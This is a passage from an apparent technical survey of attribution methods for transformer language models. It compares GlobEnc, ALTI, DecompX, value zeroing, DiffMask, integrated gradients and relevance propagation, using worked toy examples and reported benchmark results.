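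The same study found that after just one layer, the median contribution from a token itself was 30.6%. This is far more mixing than the 2021 ratios suggest. Earlier mixing carried by the residual can't explain the gap, because the residual in the first layer has not yet absorbed anything from other tokens. More likely, the two methods measure different things. Gradients measure sensitivity and include the effect of the feed-forward network, while the ratio compares lengths before that network is applied.

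Length may also be the wrong measure of importance. For example, if the residual vector is (10, 0) and the context contributes (0, 1), the mixing ratio is 9%. But if the second entry encodes grammatical number, all the information about number in their sum comes from the context. This objection seems stronger than the one about residuals because it applies even within a single layer.

### From one layer to the whole network

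A measure has to connect the layers to follow what the residual connections carry. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) does this by applying rollout to vector lengths instead of attention weights. It also includes the second normalization, which comes after the feed-forward network, but leaves out the feed-forward network's own contribution because its nonlinear function does not split into one part per token.

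They added the components one at a time and compared the resulting scores with gradient-based scores on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and detecting hate speech. The table gives the average rank correlations for BERT, all computed with rollout.

| Components included | Film reviews | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
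| Attention weights, equal residual | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Lengths only | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths and residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The value vectors and the residual connection account for nearly all the improvement. The score drops sharply in the fourth row, even though that version describes the layer more completely than the one above it. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the drop to a few dimensions in which the learned scales of the two normalizations are extreme and roughly opposite, so including only one of them distorts the vector lengths. The comparison relies entirely on gradients, which are an imperfect standard.

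Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona, changed the way of scoring each part. Their method, ALTI, appeared in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. They argue that length ignores direction and gives too much influence to dimensions with unusually large values. ALTI therefore asks how close each part is to the whole. Let $y_i$ be the output of the attention block after the first normalization, and $T_i(x_j)$ the part of it that comes from position $j$. With $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ as the sum of a vector's absolute entries, the contribution is

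$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\bigr)}$$

Rollout then multiplies the matrices of contributions across layers. Suppose three parts add up to (2, 2) at the position of "cabinet". The sum of absolute entries is 4, and the parts lie at distances of 3, 2 and 5 from the whole:

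| Source | Part | Share by length | Share by ALTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cabinet" | (3, 0) | 50% | 33% |
| "keys" | (0, 2) | 33% | 67% |
| "The" | (−1, 0) | 17% | 0% |

ALTI ranks "keys" first because "The" cancels some of what "cabinet" contributes. But ALTI also gives "The" a score of zero, even though removing it would change the output to (3, 2). A token that cancels part of what the others contribute, as sinks apparently do, can therefore be missing from the explanation.

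In deletion tests, ALTI did much better than the earlier measures. The researchers deleted up to half the tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaged the fall in the probability of BERT's prediction. On film-review sentences, the fall was 0.07 with rollout, 0.17 with GlobEnc, 0.22 with integrated gradients and 0.32 with ALTI. The order was the same on subject-verb agreement, where the falls ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Most of the gain came from scoring each part by its distance from the whole instead of by its length. With ordinary Euclidean length used in both cases, this change raised the film-review result from 0.13 to 0.30. Adding the second normalization to ALTI made almost no difference, which suggests that it helped GlobEnc mainly by correcting a distortion in the lengths.

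Neither GlobEnc nor ALTI includes the feed-forward network's contribution. Mohebbi and colleagues proposed value zeroing largely to fill this gap, and in their tests it agreed better with blank-out than the earlier measures did. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) instead extended the length-based analysis to feed-forward blocks, in both encoders and decoders.

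### From the top layer to the prediction

ALTI and GlobEnc also stop at the top layer's vectors, so like rollout they give the same scores whether we ask about "is" or "are". In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) address this for decoders with ALTI-Logit. The residual connections make a decoder's final vector a sum of what every block adds. A token's logit is that vector multiplied by one column of the output matrix, so we can calculate how much each addition raises or lowers the logit.

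The method credits each addition to the predicted word's logit to the position it came from, then uses ALTI to divide that credit among the input tokens mixed into that position. In the paper's example, the model predicts "time", and one position adds 10 to its logit while another adds 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. Subtracting the scores for one verb form from those for another gives a contrastive attribution, which shows, for instance, why the model gave "has" a higher logit than "have".

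On several GPT-2 models and other small decoders, ALTI-Logit ranked the grammatically relevant word higher than gradient and deletion methods did. Its advantage was clearest in subject-verb agreement, where that word can be far from the verb. These comparisons again test plausibility. Ferrando and colleagues recommend the method only as a debugging tool alongside others. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) adapted ALTI-Logit to Llama models to compare it with relevance propagation.

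ALTI-Logit's token scores still leave out what the feed-forward networks add to the logit. This matters for subject-verb agreement in particular, because in the same study the researchers found one feed-forward dimension that consistently promoted singular verbs after singular subjects. The token scores therefore miss some of the evidence for "is" over "are".

*DecompX*, by Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), includes the feed-forward networks and replaces rollout, which reduces each contribution to a single number before passing it on. Suppose "keys" has added information about its topic and whether it is plural to the vector at "to", and a head in the next layer uses only the information about plurality. A single number doesn't show how much of the contribution from "keys" that head picks up. DecompX instead keeps a separate vector for each input token at every position and carries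 all of them through every layer, up to the classifier that produces the prediction. Each token gets a positive or negative score for each possible label, and the scores for a label add up to the model's score for it.

DecompX handles the nonlinear function by dividing its output by its input and multiplying each token's part of the input by that ratio. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero. If a unit receives 3 from "keys" and −1 from "The", its input and output are both 2, so the ratio is 1 and the parts stay at 3 and −1. If it receives 1 from "keys" and −2 from "The", the output is zero and both tokens get zero. The parts add up to the output in both cases, but in the second, the scores don't show that "The" prevented "keys" from activating the unit.

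Modarressi and colleagues masked the tokens that each method scored highest in four English classification datasets. On film reviews, the predicted label's probability fell by an average of 0.63 for DecompX, 0.42 for ALTI and 0.34 for integrated gradients, and DecompX also led on the other three datasets. On film reviews, DecompX's figure dropped to 0.49 without the feed-forward networks and to 0.29 without the classifier, so its lead over ALTI on that dataset depended on including the classifier. On the inference task, DecompX stayed ahead of ALTI even without the classifier (0.59 against 0.52), which suggests that keeping the vectors separate also helps. The tests covered only BERT and RoBERTa because the researchers lacked the computing power for larger models.

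All these measures take the attention weights as given, but tokens also influence the output by changing those weights through their queries and keys. If the word "cabinet" causes a head to attend to the subject "keys", the measures attribute the information the head retrieves to "keys" and ignore the effect of "cabinet" on the weights. Value zeroing also leaves the weights unchanged, but it sets a token's value vector to zero and recomputes the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network.

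## Value zeroing

Value zeroing measures how much one position's vector changes, at the end of a layer, when another token passes on no content. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues define it for a single layer. To score token $j$:

1. Run the layer as usual and save the output vector $\tilde{x}_i$ of every position $i$.
2. Set token $j$'s value vector to zero in every attention head. Keep all queries, keys and attention weights, and leave the residual connection alone.
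3. Recompute the rest of the layer, including normalization and the feed-forward network, to get a new output $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ for every position.
4. Take the cosine distance between the two outputs:

$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \frac{\tilde{x}_i \cdot \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}}{\lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert\, \lVert \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j} \rVert}$$

This distance depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. After scoring every token, the researchers divide each position's scores by their total, so they add up to 1.

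In the toy head at "cabinet", "The" added (0.06, 0) and "keys" added (0, 0.4). If the residual connection adds (1, 0), the other tokens add nothing, and we skip normalization and the feed-forward network, the output is (1.06, 0.4). Without "The", the output would be (1, 0.4), at a cosine distance of 0.0002 from the original. Without "keys", it would be (1.06, 0), at a distance of 0.064. Dividing each distance by their sum gives "keys" 99.7% and "The" 0.3%.

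Vector lengths would have given them 87% and 13%. The gap is wider here because, for small changes, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so a token that turns the vector twice as far scores about four times as high. Dividing by the total also hides how much mixing there was, since the shares would be the same if both distances were a hundred times smaller. Value zeroing therefore can't be used to settle the disagreement with Kobayashi and colleagues over how much BERT's layers mix.

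Recomputing the layer picks up effects that DecompX misses. In the earlier example, a feed-forward unit received 1 from "keys" and −2 from "The", so its output was zero and DecompX attributed nothing to either token. Setting the value vector of "The" to zero makes the unit output 1, and the score for "The" reflects that change. The score doesn't show whether "The" had raised or lowered the unit's output, because it is a distance and so is never negative.

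### Why the token stays in the input

Deleting the token, or blanking out its vector before it enters the layer, would be simpler but would also change the attention pattern, because queries and keys come from the same vector as values. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to "great", 0.3 to "liked" and 0.1 to everything else. If we delete "great", the remaining weights must still add up to 1, so the weight on "liked" rises from 0.3 to 0.75. We would then be measuring a different attention pattern from the one we set out to explain.

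In a blog post called *value zeroing*, Mohebbi illustrates this with an example from Madsen (2021). A sentiment model reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." and attends mostly to "great". When a mask token replaces "great", the model stays just as confident that the review is positive. According to Mohebbi, this is because attention moved to "liked", which made up for the loss. If so, the unchanged confidence doesn't show that "great" didn't matter in the original review, or that a method highlighting it is unfaithful.

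Setting only the value vector to zero prevents this. The head still gives 0.6 of its attention to "great" but receives nothing from it, and "liked" keeps its 0.3. Value zeroing therefore measures what a position took from each word in the original sentence. It doesn't count a word's effect on how much attention other words get. Testing whether the prediction would stay the same without "great" requires deletion, which shows what the model would do with a different sentence.

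### Cost, and combining the layers

Recomputing a layer once with token $j$'s value vector set to zero gives $j$'s score for every position. A text of $n$ tokens therefore needs $n$ recomputations of each layer, or roughly $n$ forward passes through the whole model. This computation is trivial for a ten-word sentence but not for a prompt of several thousand tokens. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) timed several methods on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Value zeroing took 45 seconds per review, integrated gradients took 6.5, and gradient times input, which multiplies each token's gradient by its input vector, took 0.6. Despite the extra time, value zeroing showed no clear gain in faithfulness on Llama or Mistral, even in a version of the test that holds attention fixed as value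 zeroing does.

Value zeroing produces a table for each layer, with a score for every pair of tokens. Mohebbi's post describes the tables that RoBERTa produces for "Either you win the game or you … the game", with the second verb masked. In the first two layers, words mix mainly with their immediate neighbours, and "either" and "or" exchange information. In layers 4 to 7, matching words in the two clauses mix: "you" with "you", "game" with "game", and "win" with the masked verb. In layers 9 to 11, most positions take information from "win" and "or". In the last layer, each position's highest score is for itself.

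Mohebbi and colleagues multiply the layers' tables together, as in attention rollout, to get one score per input token for the whole model. Like GlobEnc and ALTI, this method keeps only one number per pair of tokens at each layer, so it loses information that DecompX retains.

Value zeroing leaves the residual connection in place, so a position's score for itself covers only what it reads from itself through attention. The combined scores must either leave out what the residual connection carries or give it an assumed share.

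### Three tests on agreement

Mohebbi and colleagues evaluated the method on the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, using five of BLiMP's agreement sets (the 4,276 examples described earlier). The figures below are for BERT, both as released ("pre-trained") and after further training on the task ("fine-tuned").

The first test was how well the scores at the masked position line up with the cue word, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". One metric is the share of the total score that falls on the cue. The other, average precision, depends only on the ranking. With a single cue, it is 1 if the cue ranks first and ½ if it ranks second. In every layer, value zeroing gave the cue more weight than the other context-mixing measures did. Raw attention did worse than random scores. Taking the lengths of the value vectors into account helped a great deal, but also including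 the residual connection and the first normalization made it look as if BERT couldn't use the cue at all. Gradient methods highlighted the cue only in the early layers.

The researchers then compared these layer-by-layer results with probing. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's vectors, in this case whether the vector at the masked position indicates singular or plural. They measured its success by compression. With $N$ examples and two classes, sending the correct labels to someone takes $N$ bits. If the recipient has the vectors and the probe, fewer bits are enough, and compression is the ratio between the two:

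$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 2}{\text{bits needed with the probe}}$$

For example, if 1,000 labels need 500 bits, compression is 2. A compression of 1 means the probe is no better than guessing. Mohebbi and colleagues expected compression to be higher in layers where the masked position depends more on the cue.

Finally, they compared each method's scores for the whole model with blank-out scores, calculating the probability of the correct form relative to the incorrect form alone. They combined the layers with rollout, except for the gradient methods, which already trace the output back to the input. The table gives the rank correlations from the probing and blank-out tests. DeepLIFT, in the second-last row, is a relative of the gradient methods that compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input.

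| Method | Probing, pre-trained | Probing, fine-tuned | Blank-out, pre-trained | Blank-out, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector lengths | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Lengths, residual and first normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
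| Gradient times input | −0.96 | −0.99 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.97 | −1.00 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing has the highest figure in all four columns, but some of the margins are small. The probing correlations use only twelve layers, too few to distinguish value zeroing's 0.65 from the 0.52 for vector lengths. On blank-out after fine-tuning, value zeroing scores 0.31 and DeepLIFT 0.29.

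### How much the tests prove

Alignment with the cue measures only plausibility, as Mohebbi and colleagues acknowledge. Even if BERT relies on the cue, it may not do so in every layer. A measure that highlights the cue only in layers 4 and 9 could describe BERT correctly, yet it would score worse on this test than one that highlights the cue in every layer.

The gradient methods probably correlate so negatively with probing because they measure something different, not because they are faulty, though Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that gradients are unreliable for analysing individual layers. A gradient taken at layer 6 measures how much the final output still depends on the vector at "pictures" at that layer. Once the masked position has received the plural information from that vector, changing the vector affects the output less. Suppose that each of four layers moves a quarter of the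 number information from "pictures" to the masked position. The share still to be moved before each layer is 100%, 75%, 50% and 25%, while the share that has arrived after each layer is 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Gradients would follow the first series and the probe the second, so a perfectly accurate gradient method would have a correlation of −1 with probing. Mohebbi and colleagues explain the correlations similarly, noting that probing scores rise steadily through the layers while gradient scores rise steadily toward the input.

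A fairer comparison with value zeroing would use gradients that measure how sensitive a position's output from one layer is to each vector entering that layer. Still, the negative correlations show that the usual gradients, taken from the final prediction, can't be used to measure context mixing.

The probe is an imperfect standard for value zeroing too. It measures all the number information that has built up at the masked position, whereas value zeroing measures what that position reads in a single layer. If layer 9 supplied all the information and the last three layers added none, the probe's score would stay high in those three layers, while a correct mixing score would fall. It is better to compare value zeroing with the increase in the probe's score from one layer to the next. In the fine-tuned model, that score, compression, jumps from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45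 at layer 9, and value zeroing also aligns more strongly with the cue in those two layers. This seems to be better evidence for the method than the correlation of 0.64.

Blank-out is an odd standard, given that Mohebbi's post rejects input deletion as a basis for studying context mixing. The choice is defensible here, because these sentences contain no second cue for attention to move to, and because a test of faithfulness needs some measure of what affects the output. But a correlation of 0.26 or 0.31 with blank-out means little unless blank-out is trustworthy enough to judge the other methods, and if it is, one could simply use it instead, since it also takes about one forward pass per token.

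Even the best correlations are low. One reason may be that most words in a sentence hardly affect the verb when they are blanked out one at a time, so their order in the ranking is largely noise. The results also vary a lot between models. Rollout of attention weights had a correlation with blank-out of 0.71 on Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer encoder and −0.10 on BERT.

Mohebbi and colleagues also show an example sentence in which the fine-tuned BERT has to choose between "were" and "is", with "pictures" as the subject and "hat" as the attractor. Blanking "pictures" lowers the probability of the correct verb by 0.99, and value zeroing gives "pictures" a high score. The gradient methods tend to highlight "hat", and the attention-based methods tend to highlight the CLS token. The model gave the correct verb a probability near 1, where gradients are least informative, so the example probably makes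 value zeroing look somewhat better than it is.

### Zeros, angles and redundant words

Like blank-out, value zeroing needs a baseline, and it uses the zero vector, which isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose every value vector in a head contains the same constant part, (5, 0), and only the vector for "keys" adds something else, (0, 1). If "The" has a weight of 0.6, setting its value vector to zero removes (3, 0) from the head's output, even though that vector contained nothing specific to "The". Replacing it with an average value vector would have barely changed the output.

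Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters for value zeroing, but related experiments give reason for caution. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) set the vectors for an image to zero partway through four models that answer questions about pictures, then either let later layers rebuild those vectors or reset them to zero after every layer. If zeroing only removed information, rebuilding should do no harm, but accuracy was lower with rebuilding than with resetting in all four models, by 35 percentage points in one. No nonzero replacement produced a comparable gap. These experiments zeroed whole vectors, not just value vectors. Value zeroing also recomputes only one layer, so the disturbance has less opportunity to spread.

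The choice of replacement can also change which method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that some gradient-based methods did well when the test replaced activations with those from another input, but much worse when it replaced them with zeros.

Another problem is that cosine distance treats all directions alike. Suppose the output at "cabinet" is (3, 3, 0.2), and the third entry encodes grammatical number. Removing "of" changes the output to (3, 2, 0.2), and removing "keys" changes it to (3, 3, −0.2). The distances are 0.019 for "of" and 0.004 for "keys", so "of" scores more than four times as high, though only removing "keys" switches the encoded number between singular and plural. The calculation also doesn't use the model's prediction, so the scores are the same whether we ask about "is" or "are". Huang and Chan are therefore wrong to write that value zeroing directly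 measures the causal effect on the model's prediction.

Zeroing one token's value vector at a time can still understate the importance of redundant words. In "Many keys", both words may pass plural information to the verb's position. If the feed-forward network responds the same way to one plural signal as to two, zeroing either word's value vector doesn't change its output. The residual connection still carries a difference, so the scores don't drop to zero as they can with blank-out, but they are too low for both words.

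### Sentences with several cues

Most of the sentences in these evaluations have one cue. In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) studied texts with several cues, each of which could be enough alone. They had models predict the last pronoun in texts from Wikipedia biographies. One text starts "Ron Masak is an American actor. He began …", and the model must predict a "his" later in the second sentence. The four cues are "Ron", "Masak", "actor" and "He". The test set had 287 texts for each number of cues from two to six, 1,435 in total. The analysis covered only the texts in which the model predicted the pronoun correctly. BERT did so in 87% of cases before fine-tuning and 98% after, and the decoder GPT-2 in 67% and 78%. BERT has an advantage because it also sees the words after the pronoun.

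According to value zeroing, BERT builds its representation of the missing pronoun mainly from the earliest cues, starting in the middle layers. GPT-2 relies mostly on the latest cues, especially near its final layers. Fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. The first cue is always a first name, so BERT's result might have been due to names rather than their position. Amirzadeh and colleagues tested this by dropping the surname and replacing the first name with "he" or "she", and the pattern stayed much the same. Vector lengths showed a similar pattern for BERT, while raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern.

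Value zeroing, they note, doesn't show whether the model uses this information when it predicts the word. They therefore ran a second test, value patching, which keeps the idea of changing only value vectors but replaces the zeros and looks at the output:

1. Write a counterpart of each text with every cue's gender reversed ("Amy Willinsky is an American actress. She began …"), run the model on it, and save the value vectors.
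2. Run the original text and record the probability $p$ of the correct pronoun.
3. Run the original again, but at one layer replace one token's value vector with the saved one from the counterpart. The score is the fall in $p$.

The value vector from "actress" is one the model might produce, and it differs from the vector for "actor" mainly in gender. Value patching thus avoids both the unnatural zero vector and cosine distance, which doesn't account for what the model is predicting. But it needs a counterpart for every text, which is easy to write for gender and much harder for, say, the topic of a paragraph.

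The two tests mostly agreed. Patching the first cue damaged BERT's predictions most, and patching later cues damaged GPT-2's most. The exception was GPT-2 with only two cues, a first name and a surname. Value zeroing gave the later cue the higher score, as usual, but the prediction depended more on the first name. Surnames rarely indicate gender, so GPT-2 seems to have mixed in a lot of information from the surname that it didn't need to predict the pronoun. Context mixing and influence on the output can differ in cases like this. The agreement elsewhere is encouraging, though it comes from comparing average curves for two small models.

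Researchers have also applied value zeroing to speech models, beginning with *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023). *Listening or Reading?* (Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that transcribes a recording, then translates the transcript while it still has access to the recording. The recording's average share of the value-zeroing score was only 0.02, and corrupting the transcript harmed the translations almost as much as it did when the model had no access to the recording.

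### Learned masks

An older method deals differently with the choice of baseline and with redundant words. DiffMask, which De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, developed in Amsterdam and Edinburgh, learns which tokens a model can do without. The researchers object that multiplying a vector by zero assumes that the zero vector carries no information. They replace a dropped token with a baseline vector $b$ that they learn from data:

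$$\hat{x}_i = z_i\, x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

The mask $z_i$ is 1 for tokens to keep and 0 for tokens to drop. A small classifier at each layer uses the model's vectors up to that layer to predict whether to keep or drop each token, and a token is dropped if any classifier predicts that it should be. The classifiers are trained to drop as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output within a set margin of the original. Because they drop groups of tokens together, the method doesn't depend on the effect of removing one word at a time.

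An exhaustive search for the smallest group of tokens that produces the same answer would also consider tokens together, but De Cao and colleagues show that it can mislead. They trained a small recurrent network to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. When the answer is yes, a single 8 is enough to produce it, so the search keeps that 8 and discards everything else. But the network was right more than 99% of the time, so it must have counted all the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues use the term "hindsight bias" for the mistake of concluding that a model didn't use a token because the answer stays the same without it.

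DiffMask reduces this bias because its classifiers must base their decisions on the model's own vectors and learn one rule for the whole dataset. On the digit task, it kept every digit when given only the input vectors, but kept only the 8s and 1s when given vectors from the next layer, which included information from the question. The researchers could work out the correct attribution for that layer, and DiffMask matched it almost exactly (a divergence of 0.00, against 0.27 for both exhaustive search and integrated gradients).

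On real tasks the correct attribution is unknown, so the evidence is weaker. A BERT sentiment classifier performed about as well with 46% of its input tokens masked (an F1 score of 38.3%) as it did without masking (37.9%). In a question-answering example about where a football team practised, DiffMask could discard "Santa Clara Marriott", the hotel where the team had stayed, only after 13 to 16 layers of a 24-layer BERT.

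DiffMask improves on value zeroing by tying its scores to the output and avoiding an arbitrary zero. But unlike value zeroing, it requires training for each model and task, doesn't show which position read from which, and changes the attention pattern by masking the input. Its learned baseline isn't entirely neutral, because training selects it to keep the output unchanged, though a single vector shared by all texts can't restore the content of a particular word. The zero vector also causes trouble for gradient methods. De Cao and colleagues suspect that using it as the baseline is the main reason integrated gradients showed no discernible pattern in the question-answering example.

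## Gradients and relevance propagation

Gradient methods, unlike rollout and value zeroing, start from one number in the output, such as the logit of "are", and work backwards to the input. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes the gradients for all tokens in one backward pass.

### Gradients and saturation

Call the chosen output $f$ and the input vector of token $i$ $x_i$. The two simplest scores are the gradient norm and gradient times input:

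$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity from saliency. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how strongly the output would respond to a change in the token's vector. The gradient multiplied by the input measures saliency, which is how much the actual vector contributes to the output. For example, if $f = 5a + b$, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 3$, the gradients are 5 and 1, so the output is more sensitive to $a$. The products are 0.5 and 3, so $b$ contributes more.

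Both scores fail where the function is flat. Let $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and $x = 2$. The output is 1 and would be 0 at $x = 0$, so the input clearly matters. But a small change to $x$ has no effect, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 0 as well. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function, written in another form, to motivate integrated gradients. Their method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

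$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $i$ stands for a single entry of the input, and a token's score is the sum over the entries of its vector. With a baseline of 0, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 points, computing a gradient at each.

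Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that, among methods that follow a single path, only integrated gradients, which follow a straight one, always treat interchangeable inputs alike. Other methods' answers can still be reasonable. For $\min(a, b)$ at $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to $a$, while the Shapley value gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that every such uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

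DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compare each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, their term for a baseline. The simplest version of the method replaces the gradient of a nonlinear function with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. When $x$ goes from 0 to 2, $\min(x, 1)$ goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½ and the input's contribution is 2 × ½ = 1.

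DeepLIFT and integrated gradients also help when words are redundant. Suppose "Many" and "keys" each send 1 to a unit that computes $\min(a + b, 1)$. Blank-out and the gradient both give each word a score of zero, but DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give each word ½.

However, DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a network carries out its calculation. Two networks that always produce the same outputs have the same gradients, because the chain rule holds for gradients. It doesn't always hold for DeepLIFT's ratios, so the two networks can receive different explanations. DeepLIFT therefore lacks the property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance.

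### Conserving relevance

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, treats the output score as a quantity of relevance. It passes this quantity down through the layers and tries to keep the total constant. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the amount that input $i$ adds to unit $j$. If a unit with a relevance of 8 receives 3 from "keys" and 1 from "to", the two words get relevance scores of 6 and 2. If it instead receives 3 and −2.9, the sum is only 0.1 and the scores become 240 and −232. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to limit how large the scores get. A nonlinear function with one input and one output passes all its relevance back to its input.

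Softmax attention and normalization fit neither rule. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show the problem by treating gradient times input as a form of relevance propagation and checking whether each component conserves the total relevance. Normalization loses almost all of it. Normalization divides by the standard deviation, so doubling the vector barely changes the result. Gradient times input measures the effect of scaling the vector, so it is close to zero. With a variance of 1 and a typical stabilizing constant of $10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the relevance remains.

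In attention, the same token vectors determine both the weights and the values that the weights multiply, so gradient times input can count a contribution twice. As a simplified case, suppose a head computes $x \cdot x$ at $x = 3$. The output is 9, but the gradient is 6, so gradient times input is 6 × 3 = 18, twice the output.

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. This is easy to implement, but the queries and keys then receive no relevance, so the scores omit a token's role in directing attention to another, as they do in value zeroing.

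### How AttnLRP handles attention

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extend relevance propagation to the queries and keys. They keep the rule for normalization, which they derive in a different way. Where an attention weight multiplies a value, they give half the relevance to each. For softmax they use a linear approximation at the actual input:

$$R_i = m_i \Bigl(R'_i - \alpha_i \sum_j R'_j\Bigr)$$

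Here $m_i$ is the match between the query and key $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the resulting attention weight, and $R'_i$ is the relevance that reaches that weight.

Suppose the head at "cabinet" has a match of 2 with "keys" and 0 with "The", which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Suppose the value vector of "The" is zero, so the head's output comes entirely from "keys". If the output has a relevance of 2, the value vector of "keys" gets 1 and the attention weight on "keys" gets 1. The softmax rule passes on 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 of the weight's relevance, split equally between the query at "cabinet" and the key at "keys". "Cabinet" therefore gets 0.12 for its part in directing attention to "keys".

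The remaining 0.76 doesn't reach any token. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a bias term because softmax produces equal, nonzero weights even when all the matches are zero. They count this relevance as conserved, but the token scores no longer add up to the logit. In tests on image models, *HiLRP* (2026) found that this softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance, while holding the attention weights fixed kept 0.82.

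*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split can give different results depending on how a network groups its multiplications. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Splitting the product three ways in one step would give 8 each. The practical importance is unclear, since softmax prevents the corresponding regrouping in standard attention, and You and colleagues tested the effect in small networks without softmax.

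They also found that, on BERT models that classify film reviews, holding attention weights fixed produced scores that agreed better with leave-one-out scores than AttnLRP's did. Achtibat and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Llama 2 when they removed tokens cumulatively. So it isn't settled whether sending relevance through softmax makes the scores more faithful.

### Explaining an output or a layer

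Any of these methods can produce separate scores for "are" and "is", and can also explain the difference between the two logits. Rollout and value zeroing describe how the model forms the representation at "cabinet", regardless of what it predicts next.

Gradients can also be used for that second purpose. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients inside a single layer, from the vectors that enter it to one position's output. This gives the kind of comparison with value zeroing that the BERT agreement study lacked. Choosing a baseline is awkward here too. In one version, every token's baseline is the receiving token's own vector, so the receiving token's score for itself is always zero and has to be estimated separately.

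Bastings and Filippova argue that someone who wants to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods, among which they include gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion (blanking out or deleting words). Their argument has five premises:

1. Researchers who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input tokens were most relevant to a prediction.
2. The intended user is typically a model developer, who needs the explanation to be faithful more than plausible.
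3. Saliency methods address this goal directly and typically cover the whole computation from input vectors to output.
4. An attention weight describes one step of the computation, and the vectors it applies to may already contain information from other tokens.
5. The convenience of attention doesn't make up for this, because a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

The argument succeeds against raw attention weights, but the third premise supports less than it seems to, because a method can have the right goal and fail to reach it. For example, the gradient of $\min(x, 1)$ at 2 covers the whole computation but is still zero. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method and acknowledge that some saliency methods have proved unreliable. The fourth premise is weaker against rollout, which traces attention back to the input.

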